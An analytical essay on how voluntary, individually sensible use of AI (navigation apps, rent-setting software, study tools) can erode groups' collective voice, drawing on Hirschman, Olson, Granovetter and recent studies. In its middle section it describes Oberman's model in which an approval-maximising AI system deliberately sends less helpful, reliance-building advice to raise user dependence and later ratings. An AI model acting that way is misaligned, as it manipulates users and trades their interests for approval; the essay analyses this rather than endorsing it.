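# Voluntary adoption of AI decisions and the loss of collective voice

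## Exit, voice and what it means to delegate a decision

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make a decision that a person or group would otherwise have made, such as which road to take or what rent to ask for a flat. People and organisations mostly delegate one at a time and by choice, because delegating saves them time or money. But groups also care about matters that no member decides alone, such as how much traffic runs through their streets, and many individually sensible decisions to delegate may leave the group with less say over those matters. Social scientists studied similar problems long before AI, and much of their vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In 1970 he distinguished between leaving something people rely on when it gets worse (exit) and staying to try to change it (voice).

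In 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues describe this episode in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, along with a similar one from October 2024, when travellers following Google Maps around a highway queue jammed the villages of an Italian mountain area. The drivers had good reason to follow the app. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, and 12.5% when the app sent them a different way from the one they would have taken. The team worked at Google and studied traffic during the pandemic,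 but the finding that the app saves time is unlikely to surprise people who have used such an app.

A driver who switches the app off takes one car out of Leonia and arrives later. The residents can complain, but it is hard to say to whom. The drivers are strangers passing through, the town council does not write routing software, and the company that does is serving the drivers at that moment, so it owes the residents nothing as customers. The residents had no vote on the rule that sent the cars through Leonia, though the town could still respond in other ways, such as closing a street.

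Google has changed that rule in an experiment. In *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026) report a six-month trial in ten large US cities. In each city they picked roughly 100 road segments that were often congested, and on alternating days the Maps algorithm steered trips away from those segments and onto routes that took about as long. Fewer than 2% of trips changed. Speeds rose by around 2% on the chosen segments and by around 0.35% across all the affected roads, including those that took the diverted cars. Arora and Kreidieh say they chose cities based on congestion and the availability of data, and they mention no consultation with drivers or councils. They also report that people who do not use the app benefited on average. Anyone who argues that it matters when a group loses its say over a decision has to account for cases like this, where the decision itself improved.

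It is also unclear whether a city as a whole suffers when everybody follows the apps. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated busy traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who follow a navigation service from zero to 100%. At full adoption the cars used fewer roads, about 12 to 14% fewer in Florence and 4 to 7% fewer in Milan. With Google Maps in Rome, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first and then, past a certain level of adoption, rose to 2.2% above their level with no users. In Milan, emissions kept falling up to full adoption of the same service. The simulations differ from what happened in Leonia, because the simulated cars concentrated on highways and main roads rather than village lanes, and their routes were based on typical traffic rather than live congestion. So the simulations support the modest claim that, in some cities and with some services, advice that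 is good for each driver can stop being good for the city when enough drivers take it.

Traffic figures cannot show whether choices like the drivers', each voluntary and sensible, can add up to a loss of control by the group, and if so, through what steps.

### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) starts from the observation that firms and other organisations sometimes falter, often for reasons they could fix, and that something has to alert the people in charge. Exit alerts them when customers buy elsewhere or members resign. It is tidy and impersonal, and requires no explanation. Voice is any attempt to change an unsatisfactory situation instead of escaping it, from faint grumbling through petitions and votes to violent protest. Voice is messier but carries more information, because managers who see sales falling know that something is wrong but may learn what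 it is from a complaint.

Exit can work well as a corrective. Hirschman thought a firm does best with a mixture of alert and sluggish customers. The alert ones leave quickly, which warns the firm that something is wrong, while the sluggish ones keep paying long enough for it to fix the problem. If everyone left at once, the firm would fail before it could respond.

Hirschman used the Nigerian railways as a case in which losing customers did not force an organisation to improve, even though competition is usually expected to have that effect. The railways performed badly in the 1960s while lorries competed with them for the trade that should have suited rail best, carrying groundnuts some 800 miles from the north of the country to ports. Hirschman argued that the shippers who suffered most from bad service were the first to move to lorries, and that they would also have complained the most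 if they had had to stay. The managers could tolerate the lost revenue because they had the backing of public funds. Exit therefore removed the most vocal customers without hurting the railways enough to make them change. Without the lorries, he suggested, the same shippers would have had to fight for a better railway, and the public would have put up with its failings for less time.

Both parts are necessary. If the railways had depended only on freight revenue, the loss of shippers would have alarmed the managers, who might have acted without hearing any complaints. And if the indifferent shippers had been the ones to leave, the angry ones would have stayed to complain.

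The example reflects a more general reason why easy exit can weaken voice. People who leave for a known alternative are fairly sure of what they will get, while those who complain spend time and effort on an uncertain result and have to find out, often from scratch, whom to approach and what will persuade them. When leaving is easy, people tend to leave before they have learned how to complain well, and they lose the habit of complaining. Hirschman also saw an opposite effect, since a manager has more reason to listen to a customer who could go elsewhere. It is unclear from theory which effect is larger, and Hirschman revised his view after 1989, when mass departures from East Germany set off protest among those who stayed.

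Loyalty, the third term in his title, is an attachment that makes members delay exit and so gives voice time to work. A loyal member believes that the organisation can recover from its decline and tries to help it do so. Critics have pointed out that loyalty can also keep people quiet. This is a problem at work, where a manager may take a complaint as disloyalty.

Some delegation to AI is exit in Hirschman's sense. Parents who use an AI tutor to make up for poor mathematics lessons do what the groundnut shippers did. Their child learns more, but the school loses the parents most likely to press for better teaching. The exit is partial, because these parents may still pay taxes and attend meetings. Other delegation involves no exit. A firm that lets software set its shifts has not left anything, and the staff who work those shifts did not make that decision. Leonia's residents are even harder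 to fit into Hirschman's account, because they were neither the customers nor the members he wrote about.

### Complaint, collective voice and free riding

A tenant who writes to her landlord about a rent increase is using her voice. A tenants' association that bargains over how the landlord sets rents in the whole building is also using voice, but it is collective voice, which a group exercises through shared action or through a representative such as a union or an elected council. The two differ partly in strength and partly in subject. The association can negotiate the method of setting rents, while the landlord can satisfy a single tenant by reducing her rent and keep the same method for everyone else. Many individual complaints may therefore fail to change a rule, even if each is handled courteously.

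In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described a problem that affects collective voice but not individual complaint. If a protest succeeds, everyone in the group gains, including those who stayed at home, but only the participants spend time and money on it or take risks. Each member does better by leaving the work to the rest, which is called free riding, and if enough of them reason this way, the protest never happens.

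A member's own gain from joining a collective effort can be much smaller than the group's gain from her joining. Suppose success is worth *b* to each of *n* members, taking part costs *c*, and one more participant raises the chance of success by *p*. A member who counts only her own gain joins if *pb* is greater than *c*, but the group gains from her joining whenever *npb* is greater than *c*. For example, suppose 10,000 people in a town would each value quiet streets at $200 a year, and an evening of campaigning costs $20 worth of time and raises the chance of success by one in a thousand. The town's expected gain from that evening is $2,000, of which the campaigner's own share is 20 cents.

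Olson concluded that large groups rarely pursue their common interest unless they compel their members or offer something that only participants receive. Small groups do better, since each member's share of the gain is larger. This prediction is too pessimistic. People vote, march and join associations in numbers that the calculation above would rule out, and Hirschman later argued in *Shifting Involvements* (1982) that taking part can be a pleasure in itself and need not count as a burden. Still, exit differs from voice in that it doesn't depend on others joining in. A shipper can get his groundnuts to port by hiring a lorry whether or not anybody else hires one, but he needs other people to join him if he campaigns for a better railway.

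### Degrees of delegation

People hand over decisions to different extents, from asking for advice to accepting a default to letting the system act. Rent-setting software illustrates the first two.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords a program that recommends rents daily (Fortune, 2025). A landlord who considers the recommended figure before setting the rent has taken advice. The decision is still his, though he may come to follow the figure most of the time.

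When a system's answer is the default, it stands unless somebody steps in. The US Department of Justice, which sued RealPage, claimed that the company pushed landlords to "auto-accept" its prices, according to RISMedia (2025). RealPage has consistently denied breaking any law. Under auto-acceptance, nobody has to approve a price for it to take effect, and the landlord's only role is to notice when something looks wrong. The settlement that the two sides proposed in November 2025 would require auto-acceptance to work within parameters set by the user and would bar RealPage from requiring anyone to accept a recommended price, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

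When the system acts, it both makes the decision and carries it out, and people learn the details afterwards, if at all. A passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination, and the system picks the route and drives it. In practice, the line between acting and setting a default is blurred. A landlord who checks the automatic prices every morning is supervising a default, but one who hasn't checked for months has let the system act, even if the setting is labelled a default.

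These degrees describe the position of the person delegating, but they are a poor guide to what happens to a group. Leonia's streets filled with traffic even though every driver could have ignored the app. In the RealPage case, the tenants had delegated nothing, and what critics called "algorithmic collusion" required only that many landlords take advice from one program that drew on their competitors' confidential data.

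### Collective control and coercion

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control, a term that writers on AI often leave undefined when they speak of "loss of control". Control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. A person or a group may set the goals, and control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one party can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that a group may be unable to set a goal because its members cannot come together to choose one.

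Collective control here means a group's ability to set, contest and reverse the rules and decisions that bind its members. It differs from an individual's control over her own affairs, and one can increase while the other decreases. The drivers around Leonia, for example, gained control over their journeys while the town lost some control over its streets. A group may also have this ability without using it. If most residents are content with the traffic and leave it alone, they still have collective control if they could change the traffic should most of them want to.

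The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large gathering of AI researchers, moved in the opposite direction. Researchers review one another's papers, and many would like a language model to help. The organisers surveyed the community twice in November 2025 and then, as ICML's *LLM Policy* explains, drew up two sets of rules, one that bans language models from reviewing and one that permits limited help. In March 2026, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken rules they had explicitly accepted. Such rules give the group more control by limiting each reviewer's freedom. Enforcement was easier because the organisers knew every reviewer by name and controlled the decisions on the reviewers' own papers, whereas Leonia had no such hold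 over passing drivers. The count of 398 includes only the reviewers whom the organisers caught, and the organisers, not the members, made the final decision on the rules.

Coercion also needs a precise definition, because the natural reply to complaints about voluntary adoption is that nobody was forced. One party coerces another when it uses force, or when it threatens to make the other worse off for not complying. By this definition, an employer coerces staff by telling them to use an AI system or lose their jobs, even if such an instruction is ordinary. ICML also coerces reviewers when it threatens to reject their papers for breaking its rules, even though they agreed to the rules beforehand and the threat helps with the free riding that Olson described. A rival who wins over someone's customers, a neighbour whose choices make other people's options worse, and a company whose default is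 tiresome to change are not coercing anyone, because they use neither force nor threats. The same is true of the drivers who filled Leonia's streets. Philosophers disagree about whether pressures of this kind can still make people less free.

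## Why people adopt AI that they would vote to restrict

In the spring of 2025, economists told a group of American parents that relying on AI could harm their teenagers' mathematics. More than half of these parents said they would prefer that no student use AI. Yet they offered about as much for an AI subscription for their own child as parents who had not been told of the risk. A parent can hold both preferences because once many others use a tool, going without it can put a person at a disadvantage, even if she wishes that nobody had it. People who get good advice also tend to stop checking it, so a tool they meant to consult can end up making decisions for them.

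### From advice to delegation

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish between asking an AI system for information and delegating to it. Someone who asks a chatbot what a clause in a contract usually means is seeking information. She delegates if she then signs the contract relying on the answer, with little checking, comparison or thought of her own. They concede that there is little evidence of delegation in this sense, because most studies record what people intend to do or say they do.

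Some evidence comes from programmers who use Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. They can approve each of its actions or let it proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes. They seem to still supervise the agent, but more loosely than by approving every step.

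Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, built a mathematical model of how checking fades. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, and stops checking. A year later she follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. Her goals are the same as before, but *ε*, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, has grown. In each round she does what the advice directs with probability *ε*, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes according to the rule

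*ε*(next round) = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. If *η* is 0.01 and nothing fades, a driver who starts out ignoring the advice follows it about half the time after 69 rounds. If reliance also fades at a rate of 0.01, it levels off at one half.

Oberman measures the driver's power by what she can still guarantee herself, whatever messages the system sends. Suppose a person left alone always chooses a difficult task she values over an easy one she doesn't. If she follows advice 40% of the time, and the advice could always point to the easy task, she can guarantee herself only 60% of the difficult task's value. By this measure she has lost power even if the advice is good. Oberman counts the benefit of good advice separately.

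The model also shows when a system would encourage reliance. Oberman assumes that the system receives approval from the user in each round, and that users who rely on it more give the same answer a higher rating. The system can send the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In his worked example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round and raises reliance by 0.01 for a user who starts from zero, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, the later gains from sending such a message in the first round total about 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. A system that maximises approval would therefore never send one in a 15-round session, but would in a 16-round session.

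Testing a system only before release may not show how much influence it will have over a user, because that depends on the conversations that follow. Oberman shows that an outside cap on reliance limits how much more control the user can lose, and that erasing the system's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Both measures sacrifice some useful help, and neither reverses the effects of earlier advice.

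The model is not backed by data and covers only one person and one advisor. It also leaves out that people commonly use advice to make their own plans. A driver told to turn left, for example, may guess that there is traffic ahead and take a third road. In the worked example, the most helpful answers create no reliance, which fits poorly with the case of the driver who stopped checking the directions because they were good.

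### What conversations with Claude show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic partners, looked for related problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model filtered out conversations where these problems hardly arise, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest, from none to severe, on three risks: that the conversation distorts the user's beliefs about reality, that the user hands over moral judgements, and that the user hands over actions that depend on personal values. On a test set, more than 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human rater's.

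Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each risk. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. In a typical case of delegated action, a user repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a partner and seemed to send its text unchanged.

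These figures describe conversations that could lead to harm. To find harm that had already happened, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs such as users saying they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice has little reason to return and say so.

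Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average, although ratings fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values. This gives some support to Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance, but training on approval does not necessarily make the problem worse. The researchers also tested a preference model, which companies use in training to score answers, on 360 prompts designed to invite excessive deference. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

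The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. Users may have grown more comfortable asking for personal advice, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether a person gradually stops checking the AI's answers over a year.

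Oberman and Sharma and colleagues also differ on what counts as a loss. Sharma and colleagues do not regard a lost skill as disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Oberman's driver might not count as disempowered by their definition, because she still gets where she wants to go. Their low rates therefore provide little evidence about the loss Oberman has in mind.

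Delegation can also affect a person's voice directly. Sharma and colleagues imagine a resident who wants to protect a forest from development but has little time, so she asks an AI system to draft her comment to the authorities. If the draft misstates her position and she submits it anyway, she has taken part in the consultation without saying what she thinks. This example illustrates their definition, and they did not measure how often such cases occur.

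*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) argues that skipping checks on AI output can make sense for each user while lowering the standards of evidence that everyone shares. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by skipping the checks whatever the others do, but all of them would do better if nobody skipped them. He expects the problem to arise where people neither communicate nor set common norms.

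### When other people's use makes it costly to abstain

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, ran the experiment with parents. Their main sample was 993 US parents of children aged 13 to 18, recruited online. Each parent stated the most she would pay to give her teenager three months of Claude's premium plan, worth $60. The researchers then picked one parent in a hundred and drew a random sum of money. A chosen parent got the subscription if her stated price was higher than that sum, and otherwise she got the money. Under these rules, a parent does best by stating her true price. About half of the respondents failed a question about the rules, and the researchers excluded them.

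Every parent stated four prices, for cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in her state used AI. The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of use, from roughly $17 to $28. Parents knew that only the case closest to actual use would count. More than 70% of teenagers in nearly every state already used AI, so the prices for 20% had almost no chance of counting, but parents considered all four cases likely. A parent who fills in four boxes on one screen may also feel that her answers should rise, so the exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

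Before stating their prices, all the parents read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students use it. About half, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which high school students with access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. On average, parents who read this warning expected AI to harm cognitive skills, while the others expected a benefit. The warning lowered the average price by only 36 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 57% of the parents who read it said they would prefer that no student use AI, compared with 44% of those who did not.

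A second experiment, with 999 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada, complicates this result. Bursztyn and colleagues left out the message about benefits this time, and the warning lowered the average price by about $4, nearly a fifth. It also weakened the effect of other teenagers' use by about a third. So information about risks can reduce demand, at least when parents haven't just seen a message about the benefits to their child.

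Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' position to a prisoner's dilemma. The table below illustrates this for one family with invented numbers. Using AI subtracts 2 points for the child's lost long-term skills. Being the only child to use it adds 3 points, because the child gets ahead, and being the only one without it subtracts 4, because the child falls behind. If every child uses it, nobody gets ahead.

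| One family's payoff | Other families abstain | Other families use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **This family abstains** | 0 | −4 |
| **This family uses AI** | 1 | −2 |

A family does better by using AI whether or not other families use it. Using AI improves its payoff by 1 if the others abstain and by 2 if they don't, so demand rises as AI spreads. But if every family uses AI, each ends up with −2, when each could have had 0 if all had abstained. A parent can therefore buy AI for her child and support a ban without contradicting herself, because the purchase changes only her own family's choice, while the ban makes every family abstain.

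If a warning raises the expected long-term harm from 2 to 2.5, AI is still the better choice for each family, but a ban becomes more attractive. Each family should then be willing to pay a little less for AI, as parents were in the second experiment. In the first experiment, the amount people would pay hardly changed, and Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that an offsetting effect explains this. If a child's skills are worth more among skilled classmates, they are worth less once AI has weakened everyone's skills, so the child has less to lose by using it.

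Parents might also have paid more because widespread use convinced them that AI was good. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this by telling some of 674 other parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI, and the rest that 80% did. The two groups rated Claude's quality about the same and were about equally likely to favour a ban. In the main experiment, the researchers also asked 458 parents who favoured a ban why they still let their child use AI. About 20% cited keeping up with others, the most common kind of reason. Most gave other explanations, such as that they allowed only limited use or couldn't control what their teenager did.

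One finding does not fit the prisoner's dilemma well. In a smaller survey of 200 parents, a majority said they would not let their child use AI if no classmates did, whereas the family in the table would. For these parents, the long-term cost may exceed the benefit of getting ahead. If the cost is 3.5, the family abstains when others abstain (0 against −0.5) and uses AI when others use it (−3.5 against −4). Such parents would abstain without the threat of penalties if they were confident that others would too, and a joint decision by a school might provide that confidence.

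Firms may face a similar dilemma. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an economy in which workers who lose their jobs to AI also stop buying what firms sell. Suppose that replacing one worker saves a firm $30,000 but reduces spending on the whole industry's products by $40,000. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automates bears only $4,000 of the loss. It gains $26,000 while its rivals together lose $36,000, and if all ten do the same, all ten are worse off. A monopolist would keep the worker because it would bear the full $40,000 loss. The argument assumes that the workers don't soon find equally well-paid jobs, and it is theoretical, with no measurement of the effect's size.

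Social pressure can also discourage people from using AI when others see how they achieved a result and not only the result itself. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found that workers were less likely to adopt AI when others could observe them, because they worried about how it would make them look. A student whose grades improve benefits whether or not anyone knows she used AI, but an employee may look less capable if colleagues see her relying on it.

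### When everyone's use makes AI worse

The parents worried about harm to the people who use AI. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) considers what happens if widespread use harms the AI systems themselves. Generative models can become less accurate and less varied when developers train them on text or images that earlier models produced, a problem called model collapse. When this happens, each person who publishes AI output makes the technology slightly worse for everybody.

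Baumann and colleagues study this with a "collaboration game" in which people work in pairs. Each person can do her share by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing. If she works by hand, she loses *c_h* and each partner gains *b*/2. If she uses AI, she loses a smaller amount, *c_a*, and each partner gains *a*/2. AI work starts out as good as human work but gets worse as use spreads, so that *a* = *b* − *mx*, where *x* is the share of people who use AI and *m* is how steeply quality falls. People copy whichever strategy has the highest net benefit.

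Without AI, people do the work only if their half of the benefit, *b*/2, exceeds the cost, *c_h*. When they would have done the work anyway and the decline is mild, everyone ends up using AI. Average welfare then changes by *c_h* − *c_a* − *m*, the effort saved minus the quality lost. If *b* = 4.5, *c_h* = 2 and *c_a* = 1.5, for example, each person gets 2.5 without AI.

| Strength of decline (*m*) | Share using AI | Average payoff | Change from 2.5 |
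|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | everyone | 2.6 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | everyone | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | half | 2.25 | −0.25 |

When *m* is 0.6, everybody is worse off than before AI, but nobody would gain by going back to working by hand. A person who did would put in 0.5 more effort. Her better work would be worth 0.3 to her and 0.3 to her partner, so she would lose 0.2 even though the pair would gain 0.1. With a decline of 2, some people do go back, but only until both ways of working leave a person equally well off. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when it ends in such a mixture of human and AI work.

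The result reverses for work that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings. If *b* is 3.5, people without AI don't do the work and get 0, while with AI and a decline of 0.4, each person gets 1.6. But Baumann and colleagues add that habits formed on such chores may carry over to work that people used to do well by hand, much as Oberman's driver stopped checking after enough good directions.

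All the losses depend on the assumption that AI gets worse as more people use it. Baumann and colleagues cite evidence that AI output is entering the training data of future models, but they do not measure *m* for any real task. So far, models have improved while use has spread, and developers can limit the problem by filtering the data. The game also measures only welfare. Its players cannot complain, vote or agree on a rule, so a gain or loss of 0.1 does not show whether they have kept control over how the work gets done.

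### Benefits to users and the meaning of a stated ban

People who use AI report getting a lot out of it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that users would want $124.50 on average, though half would accept about $11 or less. About 12% turned down even the highest offer. They put the total benefit to American users at $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in 2025.

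No money changed hands in this survey, and people may answer differently when it does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out effects on people other than the user, and each respondent considered going without AI while everyone else kept it. In the parents' payoff table, a family surrounded by AI users would want at least 2 to give AI up, even though every family would gain 2 if AI disappeared. A large measured benefit is therefore compatible with a trap, and some of the same economists who studied the parents have found one in social media. These limits don't justify dismissing the $172 billion, however. More than 80% of the users said they looked for information with AI, and over half got practical guidance from it. Someone repairing a tap gains from good instructions whether or not her neighbours have them.

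There is also reason to doubt that the parents who favoured a ban would vote for one. Their answers may have been cheap talk, meaning statements that have no consequences for the speaker. Parents had to consider real money when they stated a price for the subscription, but nothing depended on whether they said they preferred schools without AI. Bursztyn and colleagues asked whether they would prefer students to learn the way they did before AI, without mentioning how a school would enforce this or what it would do about homework. In a real vote, parents would hear about these difficulties, and some would change their minds. Cheap talk does not easily explain the difference between 57% and 44%, since both groups answered the same question with nothing at stake, and parents were randomly assigned to read the warning or not. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the warning increased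 support for a ban than that a majority would vote for one.

Buying a study tool also differs from delegating decisions to it. Bursztyn and colleagues described the subscription as help with things like homework, grammar or research, and could not control how teenagers used it. A teenager who asks Claude to explain a proof and then writes her own has delegated very little, while one who copies the answer has let the AI do the work. The field experiment behind the warning included a version of AI that helped students solve problems without giving them the solutions, and according to Bursztyn and colleagues, that version did little or no harm to later learning. Competition among families may explain why a parent pays for the tool, but it doesn't show how her child will use it, and Bursztyn and colleagues did not track how the teenagers did.

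## What happens to those who stay when others leave

A teenager who has a chatbot explain her homework asks her teacher fewer questions. Her parents may have bought the subscription only to keep up with other families, but the teacher now learns less about what the pupils find hard, and those who still ask questions have fewer classmates asking with them. The same can happen on a public forum when programmers ask Claude about their error messages instead of posting them, or in an office when a junior lawyer stops asking a colleague for help. None of these people mean to weaken the class, forum or office, and most would not say they had left it.

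### Leaving an institution and ceasing to depend on it

Some people leave outright by closing the account, resigning from the association or taking their child out of the school, and they usually lose interest in the place as well. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that people who moved away from their communities soon stopped caring what happened there. He thought this was true of private goods, which a person can stop consuming. A public good is harder to leave, because a family that takes its child out of the local school still lives among the people the school educates.

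Private use of AI more often produces members who stay but no longer depend on the institution. An accountant who used to ring her professional body's helpline about new tax rules might now ask an AI system instead. She keeps paying her dues because she needs the licence, and she can still vote at the annual meeting. But she no longer knows whether the helpline is any good, and she has less reason to spend an evening arguing about it. Her professional body may get no warning from this kind of exit, because its membership and income have not changed.

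Independence can also make people bolder. A junior lawyer who relies on a senior colleague's help may hesitate to criticise him in a meeting, and may speak more freely once she can get that help elsewhere. So people who need an institution less will not necessarily say less about how it is run. That depends on who they are, what they risk by speaking and how their silence affects everybody else.

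### How one departure can silence a group

People are often willing to speak up only if enough others already have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a simple model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and the adoption of new products too.

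Suppose an association has 100 members with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and the question is who will object to a new rule. The member with threshold 0 objects unprompted. That is enough for the member with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the member with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have spoken. Now suppose that the member with threshold 1 has left. The first member still objects, but everybody else is waiting for at least two people, so the protest ends with one speaker. (Granovetter swapped this member for a second person with threshold 2, which has the same effect.)

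If the 30 members with the highest thresholds leave instead, the chain among the remaining 70 is unbroken and all of them speak. In this association, the number who speak equals the lowest threshold among those who leave. If 30 members leave at random, that threshold will on average be a little over 2, so the protest usually ends after only a few members have spoken.

| Who leaves | Members remaining | Members who speak |
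|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| The member with threshold 1 | 99 | 1 |
| The member with threshold 50 | 99 | 50 |
| The 30 with the highest thresholds | 70 | 70 |
| 30 chosen at random | 70 | about 2 on average |

An outsider who saw only the result would probably conclude that the 99 members in the second row were content with the rule, although their preferences are the same as in the first row. Granovetter's main warning was against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does.

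The example is deliberately fragile because only one person has each threshold. If two members had each threshold from 0 to 49, any one of them could leave and the other 99 would still speak. But Granovetter also found large jumps with more ordinary distributions. He gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and changed only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rose towards about 12.2, the number of people who acted rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 just past that point.

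Unlike the members in the table, real people also sometimes speak before their threshold is reached or stay silent after it. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little of this randomness makes a group less sensitive to one missing person. Even when Granovetter simulated people who gave extra weight to what their friends did, the broken chain rarely got beyond five to ten participants.

The effect of AI on collective voice therefore depends on whether the people who turn to it would have spoken up early. Hirschman's groundnut shippers would have, and parents who buy an AI tutor because of poor lessons may be similar. But a chatbot also appeals to the pupil who is too embarrassed to ask a question in front of the class. She probably has a high threshold for speaking up, so the others lose little when she stays silent. The model can't show which kind of person is more common.

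### Evidence that exit replaces voice

In Hirschman's original theory, people complain less when they can easily go elsewhere. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) tests this with several million tweets to or about seven US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. It matches tweets to the sender's home city where possible, and compares the number an airline received from each city each day with the number of its flights there that were late or cancelled.

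More delays brought more tweets, and the increase was larger where the airline had a larger share of the city's flights. Compared with cities where the airline had under 15% of flights, the same worsening in punctuality produced an increase about 85% larger where it had between 30% and 50%, and more than twice as large where it had over half. Travellers in cities where it had over half would have had the most trouble avoiding the airline next time. The response to each airline's delays is measured against that airline's usual level in the same city, so the result does not simply reflect dominant airlines being bigger or running later.

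This fits the idea that exit and voice are substitutes, but Gans and colleagues explain it differently. An airline that dominates a city can charge higher fares there, so each customer is worth more to it and it has more reason to make amends. Customers complain because they expect an answer. The airlines did reply more often to people from cities where they had a large share of flights, and to people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. If this explanation is right, competition reduces complaints partly by making each customer less valuable to the airline, and the study cannot fully separate this effect from the effect of customers being able to leave more easily. The study is also weak evidence of how exit affects collective voice, because a tweet about a late flight takes a minute and needs nobody else to join in.

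*Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2022) describes an experiment in Indian garment factories that tested whether fewer workers would leave if they were given a voice. The researchers worked with Shahi Exports, the country's largest exporter of ready-made clothes. In May 2016 they asked workers how big a pay rise they expected the following month. The average answer was about $23 a month, but the workers got about $6. The researchers then randomly chose about half of the 1,871 workers in the study and invited them to take an anonymous survey about their pay, supervisors and working conditions.

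Over the next five months, workers in the invited group were about 20% less likely to quit at any given time. The difference came mainly from the workers most disappointed by the pay rise. The average effect is less secure than the finding about disappointed workers, because it shrinks and loses statistical significance without an adjustment for how long people had worked at the firm. The finding about disappointed workers holds with or without that adjustment.

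Managers saw no survey results until the researchers had finished measuring who quit, so the workers can't have stayed because the firm acted on their answers. They may have expected improvements later, or just liked being asked. This is good news for an employer that wants to keep its staff, but the benefit to the staff is less clear, because having a chance to speak made them less likely to leave before anything they said had changed a rule. The experiment shows that voice can reduce exit, but leaves open whether an easier exit reduces voice, which is the question that matters most for AI.

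A related trial suggests that a channel for complaint can matter even when hardly anyone uses it. *Sotto Voce* (Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool that let workers send their employer anonymous messages by mobile phone. Only 5% of those offered the tool said they had ever used it, but their quit rate was 10% lower than the comparison group's. Workers seem to have valued knowing that they could complain.

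### Evidence that exit strengthens voice

Hirschman's 1970 model fitted East Germany well for decades. Many of the government's critics went to West Germany, some because the authorities pushed them out, and the opposition at home stayed small. But in 1989 departures and protest grew together, which persuaded Hirschman that the model was incomplete. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) argued that the combination brought down the regime. He credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig who had watched the demonstrations closely, with pointing out that they contradicted the model.

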